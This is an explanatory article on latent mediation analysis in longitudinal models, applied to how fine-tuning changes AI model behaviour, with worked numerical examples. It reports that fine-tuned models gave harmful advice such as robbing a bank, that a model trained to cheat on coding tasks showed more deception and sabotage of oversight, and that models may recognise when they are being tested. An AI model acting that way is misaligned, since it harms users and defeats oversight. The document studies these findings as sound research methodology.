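# Latent mediation in longitudinal models and what it can show about how training changes an AI model's behaviour

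## What it means to say that training works through an intermediate property

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods that estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Social and health scientists use it to study how a treatment or a school programme works. In longitudinal studies, they measure the same people on several occasions, so that the cause comes before the intermediate variable and the intermediate variable before the outcome. Researchers who train AI models now make similar claims. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4o further on thousands of pieces of bad advice. After training on faulty car-maintenance tips, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They propose that the training strengthened a "toxic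 persona" the model had picked up earlier, and that this persona then shaped its answers to questions unrelated to cars.

That explanation contains four claims:

1. The intermediate changed: the training made the persona more active.
2. It influences behaviour: a more active persona makes harmful answers more likely.
3. The training effect passed through it: the model became harmful because the persona grew stronger, wholly or to some stated degree.
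4. We know how it does so: someone can trace the steps by which the persona turns an ordinary question into a harmful answer.

Evidence for one of these four claims is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. A drug may make patients sleepy, and sleepiness may cause falls, yet most of these patients' falls may come from a drop in blood pressure. Similarly, a persona could grow during training and be capable of producing harmful answers, even if training caused most of the harmful answers in another way. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internals before and after training, turned the persona up in the original model and turned it down in the harmful ones. They call their account of the mechanism only "plausible". Every case that follows is assessed against the four claims.

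### Total, direct and indirect effects

The claim that an effect passed through an intermediate can be stated exactly. Let X be 1 if the developer carries out the training and 0 if not. Let M(1) and M(0) be the intermediate's levels in those two conditions, and let Y(x, m) be the behaviour that would follow if X were x and the intermediate were m. Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0, M(0)) describe models that exist, while Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)) combine the value of X from one condition with the intermediate's level from the other. The figures below are invented.

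| Quantity | Meaning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | The original model as it is | 1% |
| Y(1, M(1)) | The trained model as it is | 41% |
| Y(1, M(0)) | The trained model, with the persona at its untrained level | 11% |
| Y(0, M(1)) | The original model, with the persona at its trained level | 21% |

The total effect of training is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), here 40 percentage points. The direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the effect of training when the intermediate is held at the value it would have had without training, here 10 points. The indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is the effect of changing only the intermediate while training stays in place, here 30 points. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) cancels. In practice each term is an average over people or prompts. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models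 for mediation analysis*, stress that the sum holds whatever the shape of the relations between the variables.

Y(1, M(0)) cannot be observed. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet. Suppose the workshops relieved depression by getting people back into work. To measure that path directly, researchers would have to observe someone who attended the workshops but had the employment status they would have had if sent the booklet instead. No trial design can produce such a person, so researchers have to rely on assumptions, above all that nothing unrecorded affects both the intermediate and the outcome.

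With straight-line relations the definitions reduce to something simple. Write

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

where i₁ and i₂ are constants and e₁ and e₂ are errors. Training raises M by a. Now hold X at 1 in the lower equation and move M from M(0) to M(1). Every term cancels except b × (M(1) − M(0)), so the indirect effect is a × b. Hold M still and move X, and the direct effect is c′. The total effect, c, is c′ + ab. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives the same identity in the language of regression: ab equals c − c′.

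Most social scientists learned mediation in this linear form from a paper by Baron and Kenny, which has nearly 125,000 citations according to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024). *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* notes that for one continuous intermediate and one continuous outcome, the linear method gives the same estimates as the counterfactual approach. Both lose their causal meaning under the same conditions.

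If training also changes how strongly the intermediate acts, the equation for Y needs an extra term, hXM. A one-unit increase in M then changes Y by b + h in the trained model, but only by b in the original model. The indirect effect as defined above becomes a(b + h) instead of ab. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the indirect effect as Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is the change in Y when the treatment is withheld but the intermediate takes the value it would have had under treatment. This effect equals ab. In the invented figures it is 20 points instead of 30, and the 10-point difference comes from the interaction.

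The choice of definition can matter a great deal. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but no aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, Pearl's indirect effect is zero too, even though the patient given the drug recovers. Under the definition that keeps the treatment in place, the indirect effect is the whole recovery. Two analysts with the same facts could therefore report that aspirin carried none of the effect or all of it. A statement about how much of a training effect a persona carried is ambiguous in the same way.

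Training can also have an indirect effect when it seems to have done nothing, because direct and indirect effects with opposite signs may cancel. Two forms of a school programme for aggressive children had shown no total effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviours, and Morgan-López, West and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Effects of the Coping Power Intervention*, give possible cancellation as a reason to look for indirect effects anyway. Similarly, an AI model's test score may stay the same after training because two sizeable changes offset each other.

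### Intermediates that nobody observes

Nobody observes a persona, any more than a psychologist observes depression. Both are latent variables, quantities that researchers infer from other things they can measure. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, use the example of the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine items that all serve to measure the severity of depression. Each item is an indicator. The usual model treats it as the latent variable times a weight, plus an error of its own:

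indicator = weight × latent variable + error

The model then treats what the nine answers share as depression and whatever is unique to each as error. It assumes that depression causes the answers. Franklin and colleagues contrast this with measures whose items make up the construct, such as a quality-of-life score built from mobility, pain and three other dimensions. Swapping one item for another in such a measure changes what the score means.

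A trait of a language model, such as caution, can also have several indicators. One could ask the model to fill in a questionnaire about itself, have a second model rate how cautious its answers are, and train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect caution from the numbers the model computes internally. If all three indicators depend on one underlying trait, the variation they share is a better measure of that trait than any one of them.

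So far, the evidence on whether a model's questionnaire answers match its behaviour is discouraging. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviours typical of language models, put each question to 25 models 30 times, and collected 2,500 samples of the same models' responses to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all the samples and 151 people rated a subset. Across five traits, the human ratings correlated at .51 on average with the AI ratings and at .09 with the models' descriptions of themselves.

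Caution, which Contreras calls guardedness, is the clearest case. People and judges agreed fairly well on which models were cautious (.63), but the questionnaire score correlated at −.14 with the human ratings. The questionnaire items were almost perfectly consistent with each other, so the questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks. Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making the description match what they do. If so, a developer who saw the questionnaire score for caution rise after training could conclude only that the model's self-description had changed. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states the general condition that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the items, the framing and the tasks change.

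### How language models are trained and altered

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which refines them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the list at a given layer and token position. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. The weights, the numbers that govern these computations, stay fixed while the model runs and change only through training.

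In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to a smaller set of requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes that one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement training, the model writes its own answers and a grader returns a score. A score conveys much less than a written answer, but Wang and colleagues found that rewarding bad advice also made models broadly harmful. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and results can depend on which one a researcher picks. Later checkpoints in those reinforcement runs were more harmful but less coherent, so the team used the latest one that was still coherent.

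To look for a property inside a model, researchers often search for a direction in the space of possible activations along which the property seems to vary. One way to find candidates is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few units out of a very large set. These units are called features, and each has its own direction. The autoencoder in the OpenAI study had 2.1 million features. A feature's name is an interpretation. The researchers called one feature "toxic persona" after reading the texts that activated it most, many of which were quotations from morally dubious characters.

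Three techniques change a model's activations without changing its weights. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a direction or a component, commonly by setting its value to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

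### Effects of a prompt and effects of training

Patching of this kind is mediation analysis, which interpretability researchers adopted deliberately. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed Pearl's definitions because a probe may detect information that the model never uses. They gave a model the words "The nurse said that", and it assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" as the next word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set a single neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

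This compares Y(0, M(1)) with Y(0, M(0)), where the treatment is the change of word. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that, with this choice, the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they roughly did so anyway.

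A researcher can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly and set any internal value by hand, so the researcher can compute the mixtures that a trial can never observe because a person cannot both attend a workshop and not attend it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) could therefore organise its survey of the whole field around which internal units to treat as mediators, from single neurons to directions and entire layers.

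In nearly all of that work, though, the cause is a difference between two prompts given to a model whose training is finished, whereas an effect of training is a difference between two models. Studying prompts in each model separately does not show how training produced that difference. For example, *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced how facts travel from a written prompt to the answer in a text model, and then in a version with further training on speech. The results were nearly identical, which shows what training preserved but not how much of any training effect is due to each component.

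When training is the treatment, the patch has to copy activations from one model to the other while the prompt stays the same. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, fine-tuned small models on mathematics, general knowledge and biomedical questions, then ran each original model with some activations copied from its fine-tuned version. The gain from such a patch is Pearl's indirect effect of training. Patching five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of the reference answer for general knowledge and for biomedicine. Copying activations from the original into the fine-tuned model instead gives Y(1, M(0)). *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps whole layers between a model and its preference-trained version.

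Asiaee shows that such shares cannot simply be added together. If component u acts on the answer only through component v, patching either one alone can recover the full change, so summing the two scores counts it twice. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists other problems, including that patching can introduce activations unlike any the receiving model would produce itself and can open pathways that are normally inactive. A patch also copies everything the activation holds, so patching could show that five components carry 90% of an improvement without showing what property they represent, whereas the persona claim is about a named property. Finally, one pair of models covers only one training run, and another run on the same data might take a different route.

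The outcome, Y, needs to be defined as carefully as the intermediate. In these studies, Y is behaviour in a test. Wang and colleagues scored harmfulness mainly on 44 prompts. A model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on that measure, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Behaviour in deployment, with real users and tasks that no evaluator chose, is a separate outcome. Training can change test behaviour and deployment behaviour by different amounts, and an intermediate can carry the effect on one while barely affecting the other. This is a particular risk when the intermediate is the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

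## The autoregressive model with a latent intermediate, worked through with numbers

The formula a × b, as derived so far, ignores time and assumes that a researcher can measure the intermediate directly. Psychologists deal with both problems by using a statistical model to follow many units over several waves, or measurement occasions, and infer the intermediate from several indicators. To apply this model to AI training, a developer needs a panel of runs, meaning many copies of a model, each trained separately.

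Suppose a developer fine-tunes one pretrained model 400 separate times, each with its own random seed and order of examples, so the 400 runs differ a little. At wave 1 the developer measures how cautious each run is and how safely it behaves in a small trial release. The developer then trains 200 runs, chosen at random, on examples of careful conduct (X = 1) and the other 200 on the same amount of neutral text (X = 0). At wave 2, straight after this training, the developer measures caution again. The developer then deploys all 400 runs to real users with no further training and, at wave 3, scores how safely each behaves there.

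### The equations

Caution (M) is the latent variable. Its three indicators could be a second model's rating of how cautious a run's answers are, the output of a probe on its activations, and how often it asks a question before acting. For indicator k at wave t, the measurement equation is

indicatorₖₜ = τₖ + λₖMₜ + εₖₜ

This is the earlier equation for an indicator, with weight λₖ and error εₖₜ, plus a constant τₖ, the expected score when caution is zero. The errors of one indicator at different waves may correlate, since a probe that overrates a certain run at wave 1 will probably overrate it again at wave 2. Two structural equations then connect the waves:

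M₂ = i₁ + mM₁ + aX + e₁

Y₃ = i₂ + yY₁ + bM₂ + c′X + e₂

The autoregressive paths m and y are the effects of caution and of safe behaviour on their own later values. The paths a, b and c′ mean what they did before, and the indirect effect on Y₃ is still ab.

More waves create more indirect routes. Suppose training continues and the developer measures behaviour again at wave 4. The intervention can now affect Y₄ through caution in two ways. The rise in caution at wave 2 can raise Y₃, and that increase can persist to wave 4 (a × b × y). The rise in caution can also persist to wave 3 and then raise Y₄ (a × m × b). The indirect effect is the sum of the two, ab(m + y). With a = 0.8, b = 0.5, m = 0.6 and y = 0.7, the indirect effect is 0.40 at wave 3 and 0.52 at wave 4, so any statement of its size needs to specify the wave.

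Cole and Maxwell (2003) recommend building such a model in five steps. The analyst tests the measurement equations, checks whether the model needs further components, looks for omitted paths, tests whether the paths keep the same size from wave to wave, and only then estimates the indirect effect. The order matters because an error in the measurement equations carries over into every path.

### What the extra waves add to a correlation

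If a developer measured caution and safe behaviour only once, in finished models, a correlation between them could have many explanations. Training might have raised both separately. Safe behaviour might have come first and led raters to call a run cautious. Some runs might have been both cautious and safe from the start.

Random assignment deals with part of this. The 200 trained runs differ from the others at wave 1 only by chance, so the difference in caution at wave 2 is an effect of training. The autoregressive path m makes the estimate of a more precise, but a would be unbiased without it. The estimate of b is less secure, because nobody randomly assigned the runs' levels of caution. Including Y₁ makes it possible to test whether, among runs that behaved equally safely at the start, those that were more cautious at wave 2 behaved more safely later.

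Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, show how much the extra waves can change a result. In their invented data on 100 families, a parent's depression leads to problematic parenting, which leads to depression in the child. In a single-wave analysis, the indirect effect is 0.05 out of a total effect of 0.27, or 19%. In a three-wave autoregressive analysis of the same data, it is 0.08 out of 0.09, or 88%. They also reviewed 72 mediation studies published in five leading psychology journals in 2005. Just over half were essentially cross-sectional, and only one of the rest had measured all three variables in sequence and controlled for earlier levels of both the intermediate and the outcome.

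In that example, parental depression changes over time and no experimenter assigns it. Maxwell and Cole note that their design differs from one in which an experimenter forms the groups, so the gap between 19% and 88% does not carry over to a randomised training intervention, although the uncertainty about b does.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) also showed that autoregressive paths don't fully account for stable, trait-like differences between people. Suppose each run has a fixed disposition T that adds equally to its caution and its safe behaviour at every wave. Each score also has its own random fluctuation, with the same variance as T, and caution has no effect on behaviour. A regression of Y₃ on M₂ alone gives a slope of 0.5. Adding M₁ and Y₁ lowers it only to 0.25, because both are noisy measurements of T and controlling for them removes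 only part of its influence.

Hamaker and colleagues propose giving each unit its own constant level on each variable, called a random intercept, and estimating the paths using departures from that level. In the example those departures are unrelated, so the estimate of b is correctly zero. The method requires at least three waves of both variables, which the panel of runs above does not have. Some psychologists still defend the older version as the better fit for common questions in their field, but *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* disputes this.

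### Two worlds with identical data

Even with random assignment, correct time order and every wave-1 difference removed, the data can leave b undetermined. Take M and Y to be what remains of M₂ and Y₃ after regressing out the wave-1 scores, and suppose for now that researchers measure caution perfectly. In world A, caution works as the developer hopes:

M = 0.8X + e, with error variance 1

Y = 0.1X + 0.5M + e, with error variance 0.75

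Training raises caution by 0.8, and each unit of caution makes behaviour 0.5 units safer, so the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of 0.1 gives a total effect of 0.5. Caution therefore accounts for 80% of the total effect.

In world B, caution does nothing. During the new round of training, some runs in both groups happen to learn to read instructions closely, perhaps because of the order in which the examples arrived. Call this U, with variance 1. Close reading leads a run to ask more questions, which raises its caution, and it also makes the run behave more safely:

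M = 0.8X + 0.707U + e, with error variance 0.5

Y = 0.5X + 0.707U + e, with error variance 0.5

Since 0.707² is 0.5, U contributes 0.5 to the variance of M, to the variance of Y and to their covariance.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training on M | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total effect of training on Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of M within each group | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of Y within each group | 1 | 1 |
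| Covariance of M and Y within each group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated indirect effect | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True indirect effect | 0.40 | 0 |

If all the errors and U follow normal distributions, these means, variances and covariances describe the distribution of the data completely, so it is the same in both worlds. A regression in world B therefore gives b = 0.5 and c′ = 0.1, as in world A. More runs in world B would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. Of the four claims, the panel establishes in both worlds that the intermediate changed, but in world B the intermediate does not influence behaviour and the training effect did not pass through it.

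U arises during training, after wave 1, so neither the wave-1 scores nor a random intercept can remove it. *Controlling for Time-Varying Confounding in the Longitudinal Fixed-Effects Model* (Yu and Finkel, 2026) addresses this type of problem by adding a latent variable that stands for all unmeasured common causes together and can change from wave to wave. In most of their simulated conditions, this method gave less biased estimates than methods that remove only stable differences. It assumes, among other things, that the common cause acts on both variables within the same wave and that the outcome has no autoregressive path. Yu and Finkel recommend the method as a check on other estimates.

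### Separating the two worlds

The developer could tell the two worlds apart by setting M directly. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes how a trial could do this in people. Researchers randomly assign smokers to a programme for quitting, measure their motivation, and then randomly assign them again to something that boosts motivation. Similarly, the developer could steer a random half of the runs in each group to raise their caution by one unit. On average, the steered runs would behave 0.5 more safely than the others in world A and no differently in world B. With 400 runs, the standard error of that comparison is about 0.1, so the two worlds would be easy to distinguish.

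The result depends on steering changing only caution. If the chosen direction also makes the model read instructions more closely, steering improves behaviour in world B as well. Steering that makes answers incoherent could hide a real effect in world A. One unit of caution from steering may also differ from one unit from training, in which case multiplying the steering result by a does not give the indirect effect of training.

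M₁ offers another way to separate worlds A and B without a new experiment, using information that is discarded when M₁ is regressed out. Suppose that runs one unit more cautious at wave 1 are 0.6 more cautious at wave 2. If M₁ has no path of its own to Y₃, these runs will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 safer at wave 3 in world A, and no safer in world B. Dividing the difference in behaviour by the difference in caution at wave 2 gives b, which is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in world A and 0/0.6 = 0 in world B. Economists call a variable used like this an instrument.

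The assumption is strong. A direct path of 0.3 from M₁ to Y₃ in world B would produce the pattern of world A. The stable disposition in the earlier example would create such a link, since whatever made a run cautious at wave 1 may still affect its behaviour at wave 3. The data do not show whether this link exists.

### Why a good fit does not settle it

Analysts usually judge a structural model by how closely it reproduces the observed variances and covariances. Three variables have six of these, and the simple mediation model has six quantities to estimate (three paths and three variances), so it reproduces any data perfectly. The alternative model that replaces path b with a common cause does too.

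*Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) counts 109 causal diagrams of X, M and Y that are consistent with the same data if unmeasured common causes are possible. Of these, 25 have paths that an analyst could estimate, and the estimates can differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, the true indirect effect is 0.04, but reversing the arrow between M and Y gives 0.65 with an identical fit. Choosing the diagram with the larger indirect effect, as reviewers sometimes encourage, would select the wrong one here.

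Random assignment of X cuts the 109 diagrams to five, and placing M before Y cuts them to three. The first has a path from M to Y, as in world A, the second has only a common cause, as in world B, and the third has both. An analyst cannot estimate the third without further assumptions, because any division of the covariance between the path and the common cause fits equally well. In the invented data, the covariance of M and Y within each group is 0.5. If a common cause supplies s of it, then b is 0.5 − s and the indirect effect is 0.8 × (0.5 − s), which is 0.24 when s = 0.2. An analyst can at least report how large s would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

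The analyst has to decide whether to place M before Y, because model fit cannot determine their order. The weights do not change after wave 2, so a run's tendency to behave safely already exists when the developer measures its caution, and measuring the behaviour later does not prove that it developed after the caution did.

A full panel model does have restrictions that data can contradict, such as the assumption that the three indicators share nothing except caution. A poor fit suggests that at least one of these restrictions is wrong. A good fit means that the data don't contradict them, but it is not evidence against a common cause of M₂ and Y₃. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the errors can sometimes rule out some rival models, as Cintron and Thoemmes mention, but these assumptions also need to be justified.

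### What the latent variable corrects

So far we have assumed that caution is measured without error. Now suppose that the developer has only one indicator of caution, with a reliability of 0.6 within each training group, meaning that 60% of the indicator's variance comes from caution and 40% from random error. Caution has variance 1, so the indicator has variance 1/0.6 = 1.67. The error does not change the average difference between trained and untrained runs, so a stays at 0.8. The covariance with behaviour also stays at 0.5, but the regression divides it by the variance of the indicator, so b falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.67 = 0.3. The estimated indirect effect therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The total effect is still 0.5, so the direct effect appears to rise from 0.1 to 0.26. The developer would report that caution carries 48% of the effect when it actually carries 80%.

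Averaging three such indicators helps because their errors partly cancel. The average has a reliability of 0.82 and yields an indirect effect of 0.33. The latent-variable model recovers the full 0.40. If the indicators have equal weights and independent errors, the covariance between any two of them contains no error and equals the variance of caution, which is 1. Dividing 0.5 by 1 instead of 1.67 gives b = 0.5.

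In world B the same correction makes the estimate worse. The true indirect effect there is zero, but the correction raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.40, because measurement error had been hiding part of a false effect. A latent variable corrects for noise in the indicators but not for a common cause of caution and behaviour.

The correction also fails when the indicators' errors are not independent. If the same AI judge supplies two of the indicators, a bias toward polite answers will raise both, and the estimate of caution will partly reflect politeness. If that judge also scores behaviour in deployment, the bias becomes a common cause of the measured M and the measured Y. Indicators can therefore agree without measuring the right thing, as Contreras found with the caution questionnaire.

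### Indicators that keep their meaning

We can compare caution across waves, or between trained and untrained runs, only if the indicators relate to it in the same way each time. Their weights λ must stay the same for a one-unit change in caution to mean the same thing. The expected scores τ must also stay the same for a difference in average caution to be real.

Training can easily break the condition on τ. Suppose examples of careful conduct teach a run to add polite warnings to its answers, which raises one of the three indicators by 0.6 without making the run any more cautious. With equal weights and equal error variances, the statistical model averages this increase over the three indicators and estimates a as 1.0 instead of 0.8. Since b is still 0.5, the estimated indirect effect rises from 0.40 to 0.50, which equals the total effect, and the estimated direct effect falls from 0.1 to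 zero. Because one indicator changed its meaning, the developer would wrongly conclude that training works entirely through caution.

Analysts check for this by fitting the model twice, first with weights and expected scores free to differ and then with them held equal. If the second model fits clearly worse, at least one indicator has changed. In a randomised study, the comparison between trained and untrained runs at wave 2 matters most, because a depends on it. The check works only when the indicators change by different amounts. If training raised all three indicators by 0.6 through a new writing style, the data would look exactly like an increase in caution, and the estimated indirect effect would be 0.70, more than the total effect. Internal measures such as probes have a similar weakness, because a direction in a model's activations can change meaning between checkpoints.

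### Runs, checkpoints and prompts

A developer who puts a thousand prompts to a trained model gets a thousand answers from one training run. Because the developer assigned training to the run as a whole, these answers are a sample of only one run. The developer can use them to estimate precisely how that run behaves, but not how much another run on the same data, with a different seed, would differ.

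Say that each answer is safe or unsafe with a probability near one half, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points per answer, and that runs with the same training differ from one another by a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the average over R runs with P prompts each is

5²/R + 50²/(R × P)

An estimate from one run with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 5.2 points, but an analyst who treats the answers as independent would report 1.6. Raising the number of prompts to 100,000 lowers the true standard error only to 5.0, whereas spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 runs, with 50 each, lowers it to 1.9.

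Mediation makes the problem worse because, with one trained run and one untrained run, caution and training differ together, and regression cannot separate their effects. To estimate b separately from c′, the analyst needs runs that had the same training but ended up with different levels of caution. Comparing prompts within a single run shows only whether that run behaves more safely on the prompts that make it more cautious.

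Successive checkpoints of one training run can serve as its waves, but they share a seed, data and history, so 50 of them still give a sample size of one run.

In world A, with caution measured perfectly, the standard error of ab is roughly 1.22/√N for N runs. Forty runs give a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.78, and 400 runs give one from 0.28 to 0.52. Because the product of two estimates tends to have a skewed distribution, analysts usually compute the interval by resampling the runs many times. Doing 40 or 400 runs is realistic for short fine-tuning of small models but difficult for the largest ones.

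### Two mediation regressions on AI systems

Two papers from 2026 fit mediation regressions to language models. Neither compares training interventions or infers its intermediate from several indicators, but both show what the estimates look like in practice.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine at programming a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, two targets that cannot both be met on the data they used. Across five Claude models, the single agents' classifiers caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than the basic team's did. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that team members left the safety of the whole system to others. They had another model read the transcripts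 and record whether any agent tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Adding these three behaviours to the regression reduced the single agents' advantage to 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

The analysis covers 1,054 complete attempts at the task, each by a single agent or a whole team. An attempt is the right unit of analysis because the experimenters assigned a way of organising the agents to each attempt. That organisation is the treatment, and every model had finished training beforehand.

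Separate regressions for each model put the indirect effect at between −270% and 149% of the total effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, naming one agent as safety lead improved the score by 15.9 points in total. With the three behaviours in the regression, the direct effect was −7.8 points, so the indirect effect was 23.7 points, or 149% of the total. With Claude Opus 4.6, a group chat lowered the score by 2.8 points in total, which the regression splits into a direct effect of −10.4 points and an indirect effect of +7.6 points, or −270% of the total. When direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the share falls below 0% or exceeds 100%, and it becomes very large in magnitude when the total is close to zero, so the effects are easier to interpret in points.

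Srinivasan and colleagues state that the total effects are causal, because they randomly assigned the ways of organising agents, but that the share due to the three behaviours is not. One coefficient suggests why. With testing and fixing held constant, attempts in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points lower, but discovering harm probably does not damage a classifier. A bad early version more likely explains the lower scores, because it would give agents more harm to discover and also lower the final score. The early version would then be a common cause, like U in world B.

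The measurement of M may also be biased. The annotating model received each attempt's final result before it read the transcripts, so that it would know what harm looked like in that case. It was told to record a behaviour only if it could quote evidence. If the result still influenced its judgement, the errors in M depend on Y, and a latent variable built from more such annotations would not remove them. The finding also did not generalise well to a second task, building a news recommender, where the same three behaviours accounted for 16% of the single agents' advantage and none of the indirect effects was statistically significant.

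In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) directly edited the weights of trained models. A weight matrix can be split into independent directions of different strength, and they deleted the strongest 1% in selected layers. On 400 pairs of examples, the edit raised the rate of mistakes about which value belongs to which name by 21 percentage points. The edited models also put 18 points less of their attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) on the tokens that mattered for the task, and spread it more widely. Adding these two measures of attention to a regression reduced the direct coefficient of the edit by 46%.

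Shihab and colleagues call this result descriptive, not causal, because the attention measures were not randomised and may share unmeasured causes with the errors. The 400 pairs are also examples given to existing models, so the 46% describes those models under that edit and does not measure variation between training runs.

In a separate experiment, the same team did follow training, in 12 runs on arithmetic problems, and calculated intervals by resampling whole runs instead of checkpoints. A measure of how much a few directions dominate the weights completed most of its rise before accuracy did, by a median of 360 training updates (interval 260 to 470). A common cause that affected the weights early and accuracy later would produce the same lead.

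## What a causal reading assumes, shown on a study of adolescents

The panel of 400 runs is imaginary, but researchers have long fitted structural models to data on real people. In *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014) studied whether a mother's weight before pregnancy affects her daughter's eating in adolescence, and how much of that effect runs through the daughter's own childhood weight. They analysed the same data using a structural equation model and using the counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects, so the paper shows where the two approaches agree and what each assumes.

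### A mother's weight and a daughter's eating

The data come from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which follows children born in the South West of the United Kingdom between 1990 and 1992. The analysis covers 2,749 girls with complete records. The exposure X is whether the mother's body mass index (BMI) was above 25 before pregnancy, which was true of 19% of the mothers. The intermediate M is the daughter's BMI at about age seven. The outcome Y is a latent score for bingeing or overeating, which the team inferred from questionnaires the parents filled in when the girls were about 13 and a half. The score has a standard deviation of 1.

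Birth weight, L, complicates the picture. A mother's BMI can affect her baby's birth weight, which can in turn affect both childhood BMI and later eating. Epidemiologists call such a variable an intermediate confounder. Leaving out constants and two background variables (the mother's education and her mental health before pregnancy), the simplest structural model is

L = pX + e₁

M = a₀X + qL + e₂

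Y = c′X + bM + rL + e₃

As with the two routes to wave 4, the indirect effect is the sum of the products along the paths through M, which is a₀b + pqb here. The total effect of X on M, called a until now, is a₀ + pq, so the indirect effect is still ab. The direct effect is the sum of the products along the paths that avoid M, which is c′ + pr.

A high maternal BMI raised the bingeing score by an estimated 0.287 standard deviations in total (standard error 0.049). Of this, 0.184 (0.019) passed through the daughter's childhood BMI and 0.103 (0.047) did not, so childhood BMI accounted for 64% of the effect. The team also computed the counterfactual quantities by simulation. They fitted a regression for each variable, used the regressions to generate 100,000 artificial girls under each combination of settings, and compared the averages. In the simulation, the indirect effect, which is the part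 that passes through childhood BMI, was 0.185.

The comparison favours structural models in several ways. In linear models, the two approaches still agree exactly when birth weight is added. A structural model needs only one more equation to include it, whereas the counterfactual approach requires some assumption about the shape of the relations. De Stavola and colleagues also found that the textbook assumption for structural models, that no two variables share an unmeasured common cause, is stronger than necessary. Once the analyst has made the assumptions about shape, an unmeasured common cause of birth weight and bingeing does not bias the estimate of mediation.

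One drawback of structural models is that they define direct and indirect effects by their coefficients, so the effects have no meaning outside a particular model. Another is that tracing paths fails when relations are curved or variables interact. In the Avon data, bingeing rose more steeply with BMI among heavier girls, so the team had to derive new formulas from the counterfactual definitions. The structural literature also leaves two necessary assumptions unstated. One girl's exposure must not affect another girl's outcome, and a given BMI must have the same consequences however it comes about. The second assumption is doubtful, since illness and exercise can produce the same BMI.

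The study supports the four claims less well than its small standard errors suggest. Daughters of mothers with a high BMI were heavier at seven, but nobody randomised the mothers' weight, and mothers and daughters share genes. Heavier girls scored higher for bingeing six years later, but the model contains no measure of how they ate at seven. A girl who already overate at seven would probably be heavier at that age and more likely to binge at 13, even if her weight did not affect her eating. The 64% figure depends on ruling out such explanations. The study also does not address how a higher BMI would lead to bingeing.

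### The four conditions

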